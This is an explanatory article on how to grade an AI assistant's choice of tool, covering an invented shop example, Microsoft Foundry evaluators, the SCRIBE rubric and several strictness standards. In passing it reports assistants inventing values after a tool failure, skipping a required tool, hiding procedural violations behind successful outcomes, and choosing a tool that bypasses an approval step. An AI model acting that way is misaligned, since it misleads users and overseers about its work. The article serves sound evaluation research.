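# How to judge whether an AI assistant chose an appropriate tool

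## What a tool call is and what can be judged about it

An AI assistant can answer some requests from what its language model learned in training. Other requests depend on information outside the model, such as today's exchange rate or the contents of a company's database, so developers supply tools for these. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, database query or calculator, that the assistant can call while working on a request. Tool selection is the decision about which tool to call, if any. It should be judged separately from the answer, because an assistant may pick a sensible tool and still answer wrongly, or pick an irrelevant tool and still produce an answer that reads well.

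### How an assistant calls a tool

Take an invented example, a small online shop whose staff put questions to an assistant. The developer has given the assistant four tools:

- `query_orders` returns orders, payments and refunds from the shop's database for a range of dates.
- `search_help_pages` searches the articles that customers read on the shop's website.
- `get_refund_policy` returns the current text of the refund policy.
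- `run_code` runs a short program and returns its output. It has no connection to the shop's data.

For each tool, the developer writes a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally lists the arguments the tool accepts. Arguments are the values the assistant passes to the tool, which for `query_orders` might be a start date, an end date and the type of record. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. First, the application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and gives values for its arguments. The application runs the function, then sends the output back to the model. Finally, the model writes its answer or makes another call.

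Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's schema and the result, but not the code that produces the result. A fair judgement of its choice therefore starts from the names and descriptions it had. If the shop's developer had described `search_help_pages` as a search over "all shop information", a call to it for sales figures would be partly the developer's mistake. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model received. It also suggests offering fewer than about 20 functions at the start of a turn to improve accuracy.

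By default, the model may call no tool, one tool or several. A developer can instead force it to call one named function, so there is no choice of tool to judge.

Tools also differ in how much harm a mistaken call can do. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether assistants hold back when they should, sorts tools into those that look something up, verify a condition, or commit a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The shop's first three tools only read information, so a mistaken search of the help pages wastes a few seconds, whereas a mistaken call to a tool that issued refunds would move money.

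A run is the whole record of one task: the request, any reasoning the model wrote down, the tool calls, their results and the answer. A grader uses a rubric, a set of written criteria for each verdict, to judge some or all of the run. The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's work. For some tests, the testers also decide beforehand on a list of expected tools, which are the tools a correct run should call.

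### Five questions about one request

Suppose that in early June a manager asks the shop's assistant for last month's refund total. The first question is whether the request needs a tool. Anthropic recommends tools for actions with side effects and for fresh or external data, and advises against them for summaries, translation and general knowledge. The refund total is in the shop's database, so this request needs a tool, whereas a request to reword an email to a customer would not. Assistants sometimes fail to call a tool when they need one, and sometimes call one unnecessarily. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool and 250 control tasks that did not, with the same tools attached. The older Llama-3.1-70B called a tool on 78% of the controls, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, called one on none of them.

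In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, a framework for diagnosing failures in AI agents, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) judge tool selection by how well a tool's capabilities, as the developer described them to the model, fit what each subtask requires. Their criterion also covers whether the agent follows explicit instructions about tools and recognizes when a step needs no tool.

An assistant can choose a suitable tool and still give it the wrong arguments. If the user asked about another month, a call to `query_orders` with April's dates returns the wrong refunds. The judge model in *Agent Seer* (2026) scores arguments on six aspects, including name, value, type and format, and a wrong parameter name also reduces the scores for the other three to zero. Whether a mistake counts as a selection error or an argument error depends on how the developer divided up the tools. Searching the help pages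 instead of the orders is a selection error when the shop has a separate tool for each, but it would be an argument error if the shop had a single `search` tool with an argument for the source.

Whether a call succeeded is a technical matter, and a successful call can still return information that is unfit for the task. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) tested 15 biological databases and similar resources through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific tools. The researchers confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but the information was incomplete or otherwise unfit for the task, and nothing alerted the user or the agent. In the simplest example, a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces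 and 25 in the wrappers, the code that links those interfaces to the agent. The researchers tested for faults they already suspected, so their count shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. If `query_orders` cut its list off at 50 refunds without a warning, the total would be too low, but the assistant would still have chosen the right tool.

The last thing to judge is output use, meaning how the assistant interprets the result and uses it in later steps and the answer. Soni distinguishes a model that ignores the returned data from one that adds invented data to it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tests a harder situation, in which the model has to call a tool that returns something unusable. The assistant can then honestly report the failure or dishonestly make up a value. Many tests of tool use score these responses the same because neither contains the value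 the user asked for.

### Four runs of the shop assistant

In the invented shop, refunds paid in May came to $4,180, and another $650 was still pending at the end of the month. Here are four ways the assistant might handle the manager's request.

| Run | Tool call | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `query_orders`, refunds, 1–31 May | Paid $4,180; pending $650 | "$4,180" |
| B | `query_orders`, refunds, 1–31 May | Paid $4,180; pending $650 | "$4,830" |
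| C | `search_help_pages`, "refund total last month" | An article on how to request a refund, with no amounts | "About $4,200" |
| D | None | None | "About $3,900" |

Runs A and B contain the same call, so they must receive the same verdict on tool selection. In B, the assistant made its mistake after the call, when it added the pending refunds to the paid ones. If it had instead asked for April's dates and copied the total correctly, the mistake would have been in the arguments, and the choice of tool would still have been right.

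In run C, the assistant chose to search the help pages, which hold no sales figures, so no search of them could have produced the total. The call ran without an error and the search phrase was reasonable, but the assistant supplied the number itself. It happened to be within half a percent of the truth, so a grader who allows for rounding would pass it. In run D, the assistant guessed without consulting a source. A manager who saw only the answers could not tell that C and D had no evidence behind them.

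*Willful Disobedience* (2026) introduces AgentPex, a program that checks runs for broken instructions, and applies it to τ², a benchmark that scores the final state of a database and the assistant's final message. The instructions required the assistant to use a calculator tool, but in 11 instances it did the arithmetic in its own text, as in "$248 + $259 = $507". That sum is correct, and a grader that checks only outcomes can give such a run full marks, even though nothing in the procedure would have caught a mistake.

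### Microsoft Foundry's separate evaluators

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and testing AI applications, has moved from a single score for tool use towards separate verdicts. In April 2025, when the platform was still called Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's *Unlocking the Power of Agentic Applications* (2025) announced one metric for tools, "tool call accuracy", which covered the choice of tools, their parameters (Microsoft's word for arguments) and the order of the calls. The version in Microsoft's *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)* runs from 1 to 5 and considers how relevant and helpful the tool is, whether the parameters are correct, and how many calls are missing or excessive. By default, a score of 3 or more passes.

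Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, the documentation for the newer version of the platform, keeps the combined score and adds four narrower evaluators that each return a pass or a fail.

| Evaluator | Condition for a pass | Question it answers | What it needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Selection | The assistant chose the correct tools and no unnecessary ones | Need and choice | Request, tool definitions, and either the response or the calls alone |
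| Tool Input Accuracy | Every parameter meets six criteria, including type, format and grounding | Arguments | Request, response, tool definitions |
| Tool Call Success | No call ended in a technical error | Success | Response |
| Tool Output Utilization | The assistant understood the results and used them correctly | Output use | Request, response, tool definitions |

By these definitions, run A passes everything, run B fails only on output use, and run C fails on selection but passes on technical success. Run D contains no call, so the evaluators of inputs, success and output use have nothing to examine. Separate scores are most useful to whoever has to repair the assistant. A combined score of 2 might mean that the assistant searched the help pages or that it asked the database for the wrong month. The first fault may require a clearer tool description, while the second may require better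 handling of dates.

In the classic version, when a run used a tool that the combined evaluator did not support, the evaluator returned a pass with a note that it could not assess the tool. Unless developers filtered out those runs, their pass rate included calls that the evaluator had not assessed.

Metric names also don't mean the same thing from one vendor to the next. Splunk's Tool Selection Quality requires both the correct tools and the correct arguments for each. A call to `query_orders` with April's dates would fail that metric, but it should pass Foundry's Tool Selection and fail its Tool Input Accuracy. Jia and colleagues use a "tool calling" criterion that covers the arguments, the preconditions of the call and the reading of the output.

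Some evidence suggests that dividing the work between judges helps. Jia and colleagues tested this on 281 errors that people had labelled in agents' runs. Their suite of specialised judges identified 267, while a single judge with one general prompt identified at most 154. The suite covered planning and logic as well as tools, so the gap does not show how much specialised judges help in assessing tool selection alone. Several judges reading the same run also have more chances to raise a false alarm, and the count of errors found does not include false alarms.

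### What a good answer can hide

The main reason to grade the choice is that an answer can look plausible even when the assistant used a source that could not have supplied it, as in run C. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined successful runs by three models acting as airline and retail assistants on τ-bench, an earlier benchmark in the same family as τ². Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the setting, hid some violation of procedure. The violations included misstated policies and disregard for what the user had asked, so the range is weak evidence of how often an assistant picks the wrong tool, but it does show how much a check of the outcome can miss.

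Totals can mislead in the same way. In Soni's results, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen2.5-72B had clean tool use on 79.1% and 79.0% of the tasks that required a tool. But GPT-5.4-Mini skipped the tool on 14.2% of those tasks and ignored its result on 5.5%, while Qwen2.5-72B skipped it on 18.6% and ignored its result on 2.0%. This breakdown has no category for calling the wrong tool. *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that answers students' questions about feedback on their coursework, makes "tool relevance" a separate criterion because several sequences of tools could lead to a valid answer.

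Among strong models, poor tool choice may explain few of the failures that people notice. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a judge model classified 74 failures by the three best models on a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks. It attributed none of them to tool use, and 59% to 79% of each model's failures to reasoning errors. Two features of the study limit what it shows about tool selection. Many of the tools were general ones for reading spreadsheets or PDF files, so the study's categories counted never opening a necessary document as a failure to gather information, not a failure to use tools. The sample also came from runs that had scored badly on their final answers, so it would have excluded an accounting assistant that behaved as in run C but reached an acceptable figure.

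## The SCRIBE tool relevance rubric, clause by clause

Run C, in which the shop's assistant searched the help pages for a sales figure, would fail the tool relevance criterion that Fawzi and colleagues wrote for SCRIBE. For each run, a judge model answers YES or NO to whether the assistant chose a suitable tool for the question. The criterion's wording is public and detailed enough to apply by hand, but it contains a contradiction that will carry over to any copy of the rubric.

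### The course assistant and its tools

Researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, published SCRIBE in October 2025. Their assistant answers students' questions about the feedback reports they receive in large online courses, such as a ten-week master's course in digital signal processing. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system that writes these reports. The system records 45 measures of a student's behaviour over the first five weeks, such as the number of online sessions and the share of available videos watched. A neural network uses these to predict whether the student will pass. Another program picks out the measures that mattered most to the prediction, and a language model turns them into advice.

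Fawzi and colleagues showed reports to 28 postgraduates, who each wrote three follow-up questions. The researchers sorted 75 of these questions by whether the student wanted to know where the work had gone wrong, how to fix it, what to do next, or how the course ran. They derived six kinds of tool from the results, and the assistant can call these as nine functions.

| Function | What it can supply | What it cannot supply |
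|---|---|---|
| `textbook_search` and `dsp_textbook_exercise_search` | Textbook passages or exercises that match a query | Anything about the student |
| `get_course_syllabus` | How the course is organised | Anything about the student |
| `map_week_to_topic` | The topics of a given week, to judge by its name | Explanations of those topics |
| `get_dependant_topics` | The weeks that a student needs to understand before a given week | Explanations of what those weeks teach |
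| `grade_calculator` | The student's total grade and the points still needed to pass | The reasons for a low grade |
| `sort_student_features_with_importance` | The five most and five least important behavioural measures for one week, with the student's values | Course content or reading suggestions |
| `get_feature_description` | The definition of one behavioural measure | Definitions of course concepts |
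| `impact_of_student_behaviors` | The kind of study behaviour closest to the question, such as effort or regularity, and two alternatives, each with a short definition | What this particular student did |

A simple way to grade such an assistant is selection accuracy, the share of cases in which it called the expected tools. Fawzi and colleagues rejected this measure because more than one sequence of tool calls can be valid. Their example is the question "How can I improve my performance?" One assistant might analyse the student's own behaviour in several steps and give personal advice. Another might look up which kinds of study behaviour are effective and give general guidance. If the list of expected tools contained only the first sequence, a grader would have to fail the second. To avoid this, the testers would have to foresee every acceptable sequence for every open question a student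 might ask.

### How the judge reaches a verdict

The judge model is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For every criterion, it first restates the student's question and summarises the assistant's response and the arguments of the tool calls. It then follows reasoning steps written for that criterion, and there are three such steps for tool relevance.

The judge first identifies the type of information the question needs, choosing from performance patterns, general advice, conceptual understanding, study materials and strategies. These types are broad enough that the judge can choose one without having the right answer to the student's question.

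Next, the judge considers all the available tools, "not just the ones used", and identifies which could supply that type of information. It can then compare the assistant's choice with those tools. If it looked only at the tool the assistant called, it could nearly always find some connection to the question, since study habits have some bearing on almost anything a student asks about a course.

The rubric includes warnings about two tools here. `sort_student_features_with_importance` analyses behaviour and performance, so it cannot explain course content or suggest study materials. `get_feature_description` defines the system's own measures, so it cannot help with a topic or concept. The judge must mark NO if the assistant used only these tools for a question about understanding the course or finding resources.

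In the last step, the judge decides whether the assistant used a suitable tool. If the tool was clearly mismatched, the verdict is NO, "even if the answer sounds plausible". The judge needs this instruction because it has just summarised the answer, and a sensible answer can make the tool call look sensible too. But the assistant may have taken the answer from the feedback report or its language model's training rather than from the tool.

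Under the rubric, the judge must also ignore the arguments, the output and how well the assistant used the tool. A call to a suitable tool passes even if the tool returns an error.

The word "alone" matters because the definition of a YES requires "at least one" suitable tool. An assistant that first looked up behavioural statistics and then searched the textbook would pass, since the rubric does not penalise unnecessary calls. Microsoft Foundry's Tool Selection evaluator is stricter and fails a run that contains unnecessary tools.

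### A pass and a fail on the same question

Suppose a student reads in their feedback report that week 4 of the signal processing course, on Fourier transforms, went badly, and asks, "What should I read to catch up on week 4?" The student wants study materials, which the textbook search could supply.

If the assistant calls `textbook_search` with the query "discrete Fourier transform", it passes. It would still pass if the search returned a poor passage.

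Now suppose the assistant calls only `sort_student_features_with_importance` for week 4. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, one student's values for that week include 0.0 for the number of online sessions and about 0.009 for how far the student's activity centred on one hour of the day, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Such values describe how a student worked and don't identify a chapter or topic to read. The assistant nevertheless answers, "Go back over the discrete Fourier transform and its examples before you start on filters." This is good advice, because week 4 covers that transform and week 5 turns to filters. The verdict is still NO, because the assistant could not have learned what to read from any output of that tool.

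### What the other criteria leave to tool relevance

Fawzi and colleagues grade each run on four other criteria: relevance, actionability, correctness, and spelling and grammar. The assistant that relied on behavioural statistics could pass all four.

Only the tool relevance criterion would catch this mistake. The answer passes on relevance because it is on topic, and under that criterion the judge must ignore whether the assistant used the correct tool and whether the answer is accurate. Actionability concerns whether the student gets clear steps to follow, but a request for resources counts as purely informational and automatically receives a YES. For correctness, the assistant may use details from the feedback report and add general study advice that no tool supports, so the judge has little reason to object if the report mentions the discrete Fourier transform.

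Wrong arguments fall under correctness. If the assistant chooses `textbook_search` but enters "week 4" where the tool requires a topic name, the call passes tool relevance but fails correctness, because the researchers list a week number in place of a topic as incorrect tool usage. They accept harmless variations, such as `dsp_002` for the course name `dsp`.

Correctness also covers how the assistant uses the tool's output. In an example from the human graders' rubric, the assistant calls a tool for week 4 only and then makes claims about weeks 4 and 5. Graders should mark this response NO because the claims about week 5 go beyond the data. A developer who sees a NO on correctness has to read the judge's reasoning to learn whether the assistant entered the wrong arguments or misread the result. A NO on tool relevance points more directly to a problem with the choice of tool.

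### The human graders' rubric

Two of the researchers graded 60 instances by hand and agreed on a rubric for each criterion before they used a judge model at scale. The judge's prompt is based on those rubrics, but its version of tool relevance is not equivalent to the researchers' version.

The human graders mark YES if the tools the assistant called are "in theory" sufficient to answer the question without another call, whereas the judge needs to find only one suitable tool. The difference matters when a student asks two things at once, such as "What is my grade, and which weeks should I revise before week 5?" If the assistant calls only `grade_calculator`, the judge could pass it because that tool suits half of the question. A human grader should fail it because the other half needs a second tool.

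In another respect, the judge's version is stricter. The human graders accept that several tools can be equally relevant, and their rubric doesn't require them to compare the chosen tool with the unused ones. The judge must make that comparison and fail the run if a clearly better tool was available.

The correctness rubrics differ in a similar way. Human graders penalise tool misuse only if it makes the final answer false, whereas the judge is told to mark NO whenever it finds a wrong argument. These differences might help explain why the judge agreed with the human graders less often on tool relevance than on relevance, actionability or correctness, but the researchers did not test what caused the disagreements.

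### Where the definition contradicts itself

Under the judge's definition of YES, the chosen tool "does not have to be the best tool" and need only be "reasonably capable of generating the type of answer the student needs". Under the definition of NO, the run fails if "a clearly better, more appropriate tool was available" and the assistant should have used it. These definitions can conflict, because a reasonably capable tool can still be clearly worse than another. The definition of YES doesn't resolve this conflict, because it ends by telling the judge to consider whether the tool was "a strong choice given the available tools".

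Suppose the student asks, "Which earlier weeks should I revise before week 5?" and the assistant calls `get_course_syllabus`. Assume the syllabus lists topics week by week, like the course outline that Swamy and colleagues print, but does not mark which weeks depend on which. The outline puts Fourier transforms in week 4, and filters and frequency response in week 5. A capable language model could infer from this that week 5 builds on week 4. The syllabus tool is therefore reasonably capable, and the run deserves a YES.

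However, `get_dependant_topics` takes a course name and a week, and returns the prerequisite weeks directly. It was clearly the better tool for this question, so the run also deserves a NO. The judge cannot decide between the two verdicts by checking whether the assistant drew the right conclusion from the syllabus, because it has to ignore output and usage. The reasoning steps favour a YES, since the final step has the judge fail only a "clearly mismatched" tool, and the syllabus tool is hardly mismatched. But the definition of NO comes before those steps in the same prompt, and the researchers do not say which takes priority.

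Questions about study strategies cause a second conflict. The definition gives this example of a NO: using "behavioral tools alone" for a question about course topics, study strategies or learning materials. Yet Fawzi and colleagues' instructions to the assistant recommend `impact_of_student_behaviors` for general questions about study strategies. An assistant that follows these instructions will fail if the judge counts that function as a behavioural tool, but pass if the judge goes by the two warnings in its reasoning steps, which omit the function. The conflict could also affect the question about improving performance, which the researchers use to show that different sequences of tools can be valid. It is unlikely to be rare, because 26% of the calls that one of their fine-tuned models made on the evaluation questions were to this function.

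A judge model will still return a verdict in such cases. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes the problem that a model grading by an ambiguous rubric has to choose one interpretation.

 

High agreement with people does not rule this problem out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) shows that a judge model can agree with a human grader even when the rubric leaves the result open. The paper covers conflicts between separate criteria, such as safety and brevity, but two clauses of one definition can conflict in the same way. If the judge and the human graders both happen to use the lenient reading, their agreement will be high and the contradiction will stay in the text.

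*REFINE* (Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) later applied the rubric to a similar assistant for a discrete mathematics course, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In a classroom study with 39 students, 100% of responses passed tool relevance and 93.6% passed correctness. When students used the assistant to prepare for an exam, the figures were 99.1% and 86.7%. We can't tell from the pass rates alone whether the assistant chose tools well almost every time or the judge resolved doubtful cases in its favour.

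### A wording without the conflict

Most of the evidence about what the researchers intended favours the lenient reading. They rejected selection accuracy because more than one choice can be valid, and their human graders did not have to look for a better tool. The simplest repair is to drop the comparison and define NO as the exact opposite of YES. For runs with at least one tool call, the definition could read:

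> YES: Going by their descriptions, the tools the assistant called could supply every type of information that the student asked for and the feedback report lacks, even if a better tool was available.
>
> NO: There is at least one of those types that the tools could not supply, even if the answer sounds plausible.

The rubric would still ban judging arguments, output and usage. With this wording, the syllabus call passes, and the behavioural statistics still fail as a source of reading suggestions. The assistant that looked up only the grade also fails, as it should under the human graders' rubric. To settle the second conflict, the researchers could add a note that `impact_of_student_behaviors` can supply general advice on study strategies, but not course content or facts about the individual student.

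The definition covers only runs with a tool call because the original is unclear about runs without one. "No tool was conceptually suited" could mean that the assistant chose no suitable tool or that no suitable tool existed. Under the correctness criterion, the assistant may also rely entirely on the feedback report, so a run without a tool call can be correct but contain no tool that could earn a YES.

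A team that wants to penalise clearly inferior choices could instead keep the comparison. It would have to delete the statement that the tool need not be the best and add to the definition of YES that no available tool was clearly better, which would make the syllabus call fail.

Either version removes the contradiction, but borderline cases remain. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but its boundary is not. "Could supply" is vague because graders may disagree about how much an assistant is allowed to infer from a syllabus. A few worked examples in the prompt would reduce this disagreement.

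Clearer wording may also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which five judge models disagreed most. On SummEval, a set of summaries with expert ratings, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two graders. Their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The editor model worked without any human verdicts, whereas the wording proposed here follows a rubric that human graders had agreed on. It may therefore work better, but testing this would require collecting human verdicts on cases such as the syllabus call and comparing them with the judge's verdicts under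 the old and new wording.

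## How strict to be: a capable tool, the best tool or a justified call

SCRIBE's rubric contradicts itself because it mixes two standards. Under the capable standard, a choice passes if the tool could in principle supply what the task needs. Under the best-tool standard, it passes only if no available tool was clearly better. Some rubrics also require the call to have been justified at the point in the run when the assistant made it. Rubric writers should decide which standard applies before anyone grades a run, because the same call can pass one and fail another.

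The capable standard is the easiest to apply. A grader needs only the request and the description of the chosen tool, and any workable choice passes, including one the testers never thought of. A fail therefore usually points to a real mistake. The developer learns less from a pass, since the tool may have been slow, expensive or far too powerful for the job.

The best-tool standard suits a developer who has given the assistant several overlapping tools and wants to know whether it chooses well among them. The grader has to compare the chosen tool with all the others and know what "better" means. In the shop, `get_refund_policy` returns the authoritative text, but a help article may explain the same rule more clearly. Two graders can read both correctly and still disagree about which is better.

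The argument for judging timing is that each result changes what the assistant should do next. A second-choice tool may be the right one after the first choice has failed, and even the best tool is unnecessary once the assistant has the answer. The grader therefore has to read the run up to the point of the call and ignore anything the assistant learned later.

### The same three calls under each standard

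Here are three calls that the shop's assistant might make.

| Situation | Call | Capable tool | Best tool | Justified call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager wants May's refund total, and the assistant has looked nothing up yet | `search_help_pages` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The manager asks how long customers have to return an item, and `get_refund_policy` has just failed twice | `search_help_pages` | Pass | Fail | Pass |
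| The manager wants May's refund total, and `query_orders` has already returned the full list | `query_orders`, same dates | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The call from run C is such a clear mismatch that it fails all three standards. A team that only wants to catch mistakes of this kind therefore gains nothing from a stricter rubric.

The best-tool standard gives a different verdict from the others on the question about returns. A help article probably states the return period, but the policy tool is the better source. A grader who sees only the question and the list of tools will fail the search, while one who knows about the two errors will pass it. The best-tool verdict also depends on whether a broken tool counts as available, which the rubric should state.

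The repeated query is a mistake only because of when the assistant makes it. `query_orders` is the right tool for finding the total, but the assistant already has the complete list, so a second call can't add anything.

### From a relevance check to a five-point scale

An early check by a judge model was looser than any of these standards. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, studied "tool hallucination", their term for choosing an unsuitable tool or misusing a suitable one. They gave GPT-4o the user's query and one tool's description and parameters. The judge had to answer Relevant if the tool could be used to solve the query, Irrelevant if the tool's purpose had nothing to do with the query, and Unsure if the tool might be relevant or the description was too thin to tell.

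Since this judge was not given the other tools, it could not assess whether a better one existed. It might also pass run C, because the help pages do discuss refunds and are hardly "completely irrelevant" to a question about them. Human reviewers found 48 of 50 sampled verdicts on tool relevance errors correct, but this mostly shows that the judge was right when it flagged an error. Xu and colleagues treated timing as a separate type of error, defined narrowly as calling the same tool again with identical inputs and outputs. The repeated query in the table would qualify.

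They then built the check into a training method called Relign. They sampled several possible next steps from a model and sorted them into correct calls, hallucinated calls and "indecisive" actions, such as switching tools or asking the user for more information. The training taught the model to prefer a correct call to an indecisive action, and an indecisive action to a hallucinated call. Any call that passes the lenient check therefore ranks above switching tools, which gives the model little reason to look for a better tool.

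*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a single scale to rate both whether the chosen tool can do the job and how it compares with the alternatives. The judge, also GPT-4o, receives the assistant's current context, the available tools, the chosen tool and a description of the subtask. It reasons step by step and then gives a score from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table below show how each score fits the capable-tool and best-tool standards.

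| Score | Wording in the rubric | Capable tool | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Best available tool for the subtask" | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | "Valid tool but better alternative exists" | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | "Correct category but suboptimal tool" | Unclear | Fail |
| 2 | "Wrong category but may produce some useful output" | Usually fail | Fail |
| 1 | "Cannot accomplish the subtask" | Fail | Fail |

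The rubric is weakest at distinguishing a score of 3 from a 4. Both describe a tool that is worse than another, and the rubric leaves unclear whether a tool that scores 3 can do the job. By default, Guo and colleagues fail a tool choice only if it scores below 3, so their pass mark is close to the capable standard or slightly below it. A team could apply the best-tool standard to the same judge's scores by raising the pass mark to 5.

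AgentEval also divides a run into steps and records which steps depend on which. The judge grades a tool choice against what the assistant had received from earlier steps, and compares only the plan with the user's original request. Suppose the manager wants the refund total, but the assistant's plan says to look up the refund rules. A call to `get_refund_policy` then deserves a 5, and the judge should mark down the plan instead. This makes the source of a mistake easier to find, but a developer who reads only the tool scores could think the run went well.

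To test the judge, experts rated 987 steps from 150 runs in customer service, data analysis and document processing. Agreement between the judge and the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.92 for tool selection accuracy, the highest of the nine measures that Guo and colleagues list, and 0.85 for tool relevance. However, the assistants had only five to eight tools, which made the best one easier to identify than it would be among sixty.

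Their full table of ratings, which covers all kinds of steps, gives some idea of how strictness affects agreement between the judge and the experts. The two reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on 96.8% of the steps if a 3 counts as a pass, and on 93.3% if only a 5 does. The stricter pass mark therefore about doubles disagreement, from 3.2% to 6.7% of the steps.

### Rubrics that demand the best tool

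Arize, which makes software for monitoring and testing AI applications, applies the best-tool standard in its *Agent Tool Selection* prompt and instructs the judge to "be strict". A call is correct only if the tool is "clearly the best fit", appears in the list of available tools, and is justified by explicit information in the question. It is incorrect if a more appropriate tool exists or the tool would not produce a relevant answer. The judge must ignore the call's arguments and reply with a single word.

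This wording works badly for ties. If a help article and the policy tool would serve a request equally well, neither is clearly the best fit, so the assistant can fail whichever it chooses. A team with overlapping tools should add a rule that choosing any of several equally good tools passes.

A larger problem is that the judge has to decide from the question alone. Suppose the manager asks why refunds were so high in May. The assistant calls `query_orders` and finds that most of the refunds were for items bought more than two months earlier. It then calls `get_refund_policy` to check whether the shop should have paid them. That step is sensible, but the question did not mention the policy, so a judge who follows the prompt literally should fail the call. The prompt works better for assistants that answer each request with one call.

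Arize has another evaluator in Phoenix, its software for recording and evaluating runs. A choice passes if the assistant picked the best available tool, the tool exists, the selection is "safe and appropriate", and the number of tools is right for the task. The last condition could catch the repeated query in the shop. A choice fails if the assistant invented a tool, picked a "suboptimal or irrelevant" one, or misjudged whether it needed a tool.

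Arize mentions safety only in the conditions for passing and does not define it there. If the assistant picks a tool that finishes the job fastest but bypasses an approval step, one judge may call it the best tool and another may call it unsafe. Arize recommends adapting the prompt to one's own use, and a definition of "safe" would be a good first addition. For example, a team could classify a tool that changes records as unsafe for a request that only asks for information.

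### Rubrics that judge the moment of the call

The clearest published test of timing is the *Tool Selection Accuracy Evaluator* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. A judge model gives a separate yes or no for each call, so the developer can see where a run went wrong. It bases its answer on the available tools, the conversation so far, and the call and its arguments, and answers no if the call was unjustified, premature or inappropriate.

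A call is premature if the assistant makes it before gathering the information it needs. If the manager asks whether a customer can still return an order, the assistant may need `run_code` to count the days since the purchase. Calling it before looking up the purchase date is premature, even though `run_code` can do the calculation and may be the best tool for it.

The Strands evaluator is less definite about cases where several tools could be appropriate. Strands Agents advises developers to refine the tool descriptions and prompts, so the judge still has to decide how much better another tool must be before a choice fails. Judging each call separately also misses cases where the assistant skipped a call, because there is no call to judge.

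Developers can avoid general words such as "best" and "justified" by writing their own rules. Google's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, describes an evaluator that takes a list of yes-or-no statements. One of its examples is "The agent calls the GeoCoding tool before calling the GetWeather tool." A judge model checks each statement several times, and the evaluator uses the majority verdict.

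For the shop, a developer could write "The assistant takes refund totals from `query_orders`" and "The assistant does not repeat a successful query with the same arguments." Graders will rarely disagree about rules like these, but each rule covers only the situations its author had in mind. A request about delivery times would need new rules.

Google also offers an exact check against a list of expected calls, which gives a score of zero if the tool names, arguments or order differ at all. It suits procedures that allow only one correct sequence. The written rules are less strict, since the assistant can make other calls as long as it follows the rules.

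### Unusual but workable uses

Suppose the manager asks whether the shop's website was down last night. None of the four tools monitors the website, but the assistant calls `query_orders` for that night and finds steady orders until 22:00, then none until 03:00. The gap is useful evidence, and no other tool could have supplied any, so the call should pass under all three standards, provided that the assistant doesn't present the gap as proof. A grader who goes by the tool's name might wrongly call this a mismatch.

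*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies such uses with household objects instead of software. It defines a tool by what its physical properties allow a person to do with it, so a key counts as a tool for opening a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. Each of its roughly 14,000 tasks describes a problem and several objects, and the model has to identify which object, and which part of it, would work. A grader of software tools can borrow this definition and ask what a tool's output would let the assistant establish, whatever the developer intended it for.

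It also took the researchers a lot of work to leave each task with one best answer. They used a language model to compare each intended solution with the other parts of the same object and with the other objects, considering how accessible, safe, practical and typical each option was. They replaced the intended solution if another part of the object was better, and left out any other object that was better. A working assistant's tools haven't been screened this way, so a grader looking for the best tool will often find several defensible answers.

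On average, the ten models picked the right object in 51% of tasks, but both the right object and the right part in only 19%. An assistant can evidently name a suitable tool without knowing what makes it suitable. When a call is unusual, the grader should therefore look for signs that the assistant had a workable plan. In the website example, the dates in the query are some evidence of one.

### Tools that can do almost anything

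If the developer connected the shop's `run_code` to the database and the website's files, the assistant could use it to total the refunds, read the policy or search the help pages. Every call to `run_code` would then pass the capable standard, whatever the request. The same problem arises with a command line, which lets an assistant run any program on a computer.

With a tool like `run_code`, the grader can treat the program the assistant writes as the choice of tool, and check whether the source it reads could supply the answer. A program that reads the refunds table and one that searches the help pages are both calls to `run_code`, but only the first could produce the refund total. This blurs the line between choosing a tool and choosing its arguments, but there is little to grade in the choice of `run_code` alone.

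A rubric can also favor a narrower tool whenever one can do the job. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to define the correct answer. It ranks tools on five levels, from those that only observe to those that make bulk or administrative changes. Among the sets of tools that can do the job, the correct one is the set whose most powerful tool has the lowest level. If several sets tie, the smallest is correct. The broader tools can often do the narrower ones' work, usually with fewer arguments.

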